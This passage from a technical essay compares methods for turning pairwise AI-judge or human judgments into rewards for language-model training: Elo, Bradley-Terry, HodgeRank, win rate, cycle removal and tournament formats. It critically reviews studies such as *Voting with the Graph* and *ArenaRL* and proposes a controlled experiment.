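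Other tests don't produce a consistent winner either. Tang, Zhang and colleagues, in their study of ties, found Elo the least accurate of four systems on votes about search agents, whereas Daynauth and colleagues found it the most accurate on Arena data.

### Training language models on pooled judgments

*Voting with the Graph* tests whether the method of pooling pairwise verdicts affects a language model trained on the results. The researchers sampled groups of responses to 1,000 prompts and had an AI judge, Qwen3-32B, compare every pair in each group. They turned the verdicts into rewards in several ways and trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter model with GSPO, a similar algorithm. They trained each version with five random seeds.

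Their own method removes judgments that contribute to cycles by searching for an order of the responses that contradicts few judgments and discarding those that contradict it. It then rewards each response by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. They compared this method with win rate, Elo, HodgeRank, Rank Centrality and Plackett-Luce. Rank Centrality uses a random walk, and Plackett-Luce extends Bradley-Terry to longer rankings but is identical to it for pairs. In two other methods, the judge did not compare pairs. It graded each response from 1 to 10 in one and ranked the whole group at once in the other.

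The table shows the average scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with the standard deviation across the five runs. GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

| Source of the reward | 14B model with GRPO | 8B model with GSPO |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 49.2 ± 0.6 |
| Separate grades | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 50.2 ± 1.1 |
| One ranking of the group | 49.4 ± 1.2 | 50.8 ± 0.7 |
| Win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 51.9 ± 0.8 |
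| Elo | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 50.9 ± 1.5 |
| Plackett-Luce | 51.5 ± 1.5 | – |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 | – |
| Rank Centrality | 49.9 ± 0.8 | – |
| Cycle removal | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 52.5 ± 1.0 |

Elo scored 0.4 points higher than win rate with the larger model and 1.0 points lower with the smaller one. The standard errors of these differences are about 0.7 and 0.8 points, so neither difference shows that one method is better. Switching from separate grades to pairwise win rates raised scores more, by 3.2 and 1.7 points.

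The experiment was unlikely to find large differences because the judge compared every pair of responses. In such a balanced design, Bradley-Terry, HodgeRank and win rate all rank responses by number of wins, apart from ties. The rewards therefore differ mainly in their spacing, and GRPO's rescaling removes any uniform difference in scale.

Comparing HodgeRank with win rate helps show how noisy the results are. When every pair has one judgment, a response's HodgeRank score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of responses in the group. If ties count as half a win, this is win rate on another scale, and rescaling within the group makes the two rewards identical. Yet HodgeRank scored 0.9 points higher than win rate, a larger lead than Elo's. Unless HodgeRank and win rate treated ties very differently, most of that gap is probably due to chance.

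The study's version of Elo is also closer to Bradley-Terry than to the Elo used in chess. It goes through the same judgments repeatedly with K = 32, and stops when no update exceeds 0.01 points or after 100 passes. After a decisive result, the update is that small only if the winner was already about 1,400 points ahead, so the program will nearly always run all 100 passes. The repetition largely removes Elo's slow convergence, but the order of the judgments can still give different ratings to responses with equal wins.

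Rank Centrality did clearly worse than the other pooling methods, but the algorithm printed in the paper appears to be wrong. Its random walk moves from a winner to the responses it beat, so weak responses get the highest scores. With two responses, the loser gets a reward of 2/3 and the winner 1/3. If the researchers' code did the same, the poor result doesn't show how well Rank Centrality itself works. The printed version of Plackett-Luce has no safeguard against infinite scores, so a response with no wins gets a reward of minus infinity. The working code must have handled this, and how it did so would affect the spacing of the rewards.

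Elo and win rate differed more clearly on WritingBench, where another AI judge graded writing. Win rate scored 8.44 with the larger model and 8.39 with the smaller one, while Elo scored 8.32 and 8.19. The standard deviations across runs were at most 0.07, so each gap is more than four standard errors. This is the study's best evidence that changing the pooling method can change the trained model, and it favors counting wins. The two methods should produce nearly the same rankings, so the likely causes are differences in how they space scores or treat ties, or Elo's sensitivity to the order of comparisons.

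### How much cycles contribute

*Voting with the Graph* tested LLM judges on RewardBench 2, which has one good response and three worse ones per prompt. It found cycles in the judgments for 5.0% of prompts with GPT-5.2 as judge and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that picked the winner of each pair at random would produce cycles for 62.5% of prompts. The rate could be higher in training, because responses sampled from one model may be more alike than the benchmark's good and bad ones.

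Cycles also become more common as groups grow. In the paper's simulations with eight to twelve responses, a judge who erred in 10% of comparisons produced a cycle in 94.7% of groups. The cycle rate in groups of four responses is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in groups of eight.

The wording of the judge's prompt also affected the cycle rate, which ranged from 2.3% to 6.7% across four prompts with Qwen3-32B as judge. The lowest rate came from a prompt that told the judge to call a tie whenever it was in doubt. That prompt also gave the lowest accuracy, 76.8%, compared with 85.7% for the prompt with the most cycles. The study leaves ties out when it looks for cycles, so a judge that called everything a tie would produce none, and a lower cycle rate doesn't necessarily mean better judgments.

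Elo scored 0.4 points above win rate under three of the four prompts and 0.6 below it under the fourth. Elo's scores were lower under prompts with higher cycle rates, with a correlation of −0.9, but a correlation across four prompts is weak evidence. Cycle removal scored highest under all four, by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

Cycle removal can have a real advantage over HodgeRank only in groups that contain a cycle, because in other groups it keeps every judgment and produces the same rewards. In the main comparison with the larger model, cycle removal beat win rate by 1.3 points, about two standard errors, and HodgeRank by only 0.4. The simulations support the idea behind the method, since 85% of the judgments it removed were errors, compared with 20% of all judgments. But they assume that every group has a true order and that errors are independent. The paper acknowledges that the method could discard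 valid preferences if people disagree for good reasons.

### Tournaments with fewer comparisons

Judging every pair requires many more judgments as groups grow, with 120 needed for 16 responses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five tournament formats in *ArenaRL* for training AI agents on open-ended tasks such as planning a trip. They chose comparisons because grading each attempt separately failed to distinguish good attempts. As the agent improved, most of its attempts got grades between 0.8 and 0.9, and the random variation in the grades was about as large as the differences between attempts.

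Their standard for accuracy is a full round robin, in which an AI judge compares every pair and each attempt's score is its win rate. The alternative with the fewest comparisons matches every attempt against one reference, which the agent produces by choosing its most likely output at each step. For eight attempts, this takes seven comparisons instead of 28, but it gives little information about the order of two attempts that both beat the reference.

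An elimination tournament also takes seven comparisons, but a random bracket can eliminate a good attempt early. Even if the judge never errs, the two best of eight attempts have a 43% chance of landing in the same half of the bracket, where one must eliminate the other before the final. ArenaRL therefore uses the comparisons with the reference to seed the bracket, so that the attempts that appear best meet late. Seeding and elimination together take about 14 comparisons. According to the paper, this format is nearly as accurate as the full round robin, while random single and double elimination are less reliable.

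The comparison does not settle whether a method that reproduces the round-robin ranking also finds the best response, because that ranking includes the judge's mistakes. An elimination tournament is better at identifying the best response than the worst. Half of the attempts lose in the first round, some to the strongest opponents, and their average scores from earlier comparisons decide their order. A developer who creates preference labels by pairing the best response with the worst could therefore trust the chosen response more than the rejected one.

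*Tournament-GRPO* replaces the single bracket with several random ones. In its simplest version, eight responses are compared in each elimination tournament, and a response's reward is its total number of wins across all the tournaments. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports and compared this reward with each response's win rate against all the others. The table gives the overall scores on Deep Research Bench after one and two passes through the training data.

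| Reward | Judgments per prompt | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over every pair | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| 8 tournaments | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |

Scores rose and fell as the number of tournaments increased, although more tournaments should make the reward less noisy. Three tournaments gave the best result after one pass and the worst after two. Scores were just as erratic in a second version, in which the judge picks two winners from each group of four. With eight tournaments, this version had the lowest score of all ten settings after one pass, 41.17, and the highest after two, 55.09.

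The paper emphasizes that the highest tournament score is 4.52 points above pairwise win rate, but this compares the best of ten tournament settings with a single win-rate run. After two passes, the ten settings average 51.8, only 1.2 points above win rate, and four of them score below it. Their standard deviation is about 3.1 points. With that much random variation, the best of ten scores would typically be 4.8 points above their average, and here it is 3.3 above. The results show that random tournaments can work about as well as judging every pair, but not that they work better.

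Neither study fits a rating system to its incomplete tournaments, where the choice of system matters more than in a round robin. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software engineering agents, does fit Bradley-Terry to partial results. It compares attempts that had the same outcome, in groups of up to eight, using up to five rounds of a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs attempts with similar records. Eight attempts need 20 comparisons instead of the 28 in a round robin.

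Win rate is a poor score for such a tournament, because an attempt that keeps winning meets stronger opponents. The paper's Bradley-Terry fit, which penalizes large scores, corrects for this. A developer could learn more about rating systems by running Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill on these partial results than by running another round robin.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained reward models on one set of human judgments scored by Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and TrueSkill in turn. The studies that use human judgments rate whole models and don't train on the ratings. *Voting with the Graph* trains a language model directly on the scores, without a reward model, but it uses an AI judge and omits Glicko and TrueSkill. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) tried both Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill but chose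 Thurstone's model. It describes the other two as abandoned attempts, not as parts of a controlled comparison.

A suitable experiment could start with 1,000 prompts and eight responses to each. Three people judging every pair would produce 84,000 judgments, about as many as in Anthropic's first dataset. The researchers would set aside 200 prompts for testing and use the rest to create several training sets. One would contain a single judgment of every pair. Others would contain only 12 randomly chosen pairs per prompt, pairs from a Swiss tournament, or pairs from a lopsided schedule that compares some good responses mostly with bad ones.

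The researchers would score the responses in each training set with each rating system, using settings chosen in advance. They would make labels from all the scores in the same way, once from best-against-worst pairs and once from every pair, and train the same reward model on each set of labels with several random seeds. They would also need three controls. Training directly on the judgments would show whether a rating step helps at all, and using win rates as the scores would show whether adjusting for opponents helps. Running Elo on the same judgments in two different orders would show how much difference the order alone makes.

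Counting how many labels change between systems would give much of the answer before any training. Suppose two systems disagree on 2% of the labels, and one of them is right in 60% of those cases. Its labels then contain only 0.4 percentage points fewer errors than the other's, which would be hard to detect in a trained reward model. In the training set with every pair, Bradley-Terry and a single Glicko period must give the same order, so any difference between them could come only from ties in the scores or from targets that use the spacing between scores. The labels should differ most in the Swiss and lopsided sets.

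The 200 test prompts would provide 5,600 pairs, each judged by a majority vote of three people. If two reward models disagreed on 10% of those pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be at least 0.4 percentage points. The experiment could detect a difference of one or two points, but not the smaller differences that a 2% change in labels would produce.

Researchers could run a version that needs no new judgments by using OpenAssistant's data, in which several volunteers ranked the same replies. They could split the rankings into pairs, hide some of the pairs, and count how many labels each system changes. Because one person's ranking can't contain cycles, this would underestimate the disagreement that separate judgments produce, but it would test the effect of missing pairs.
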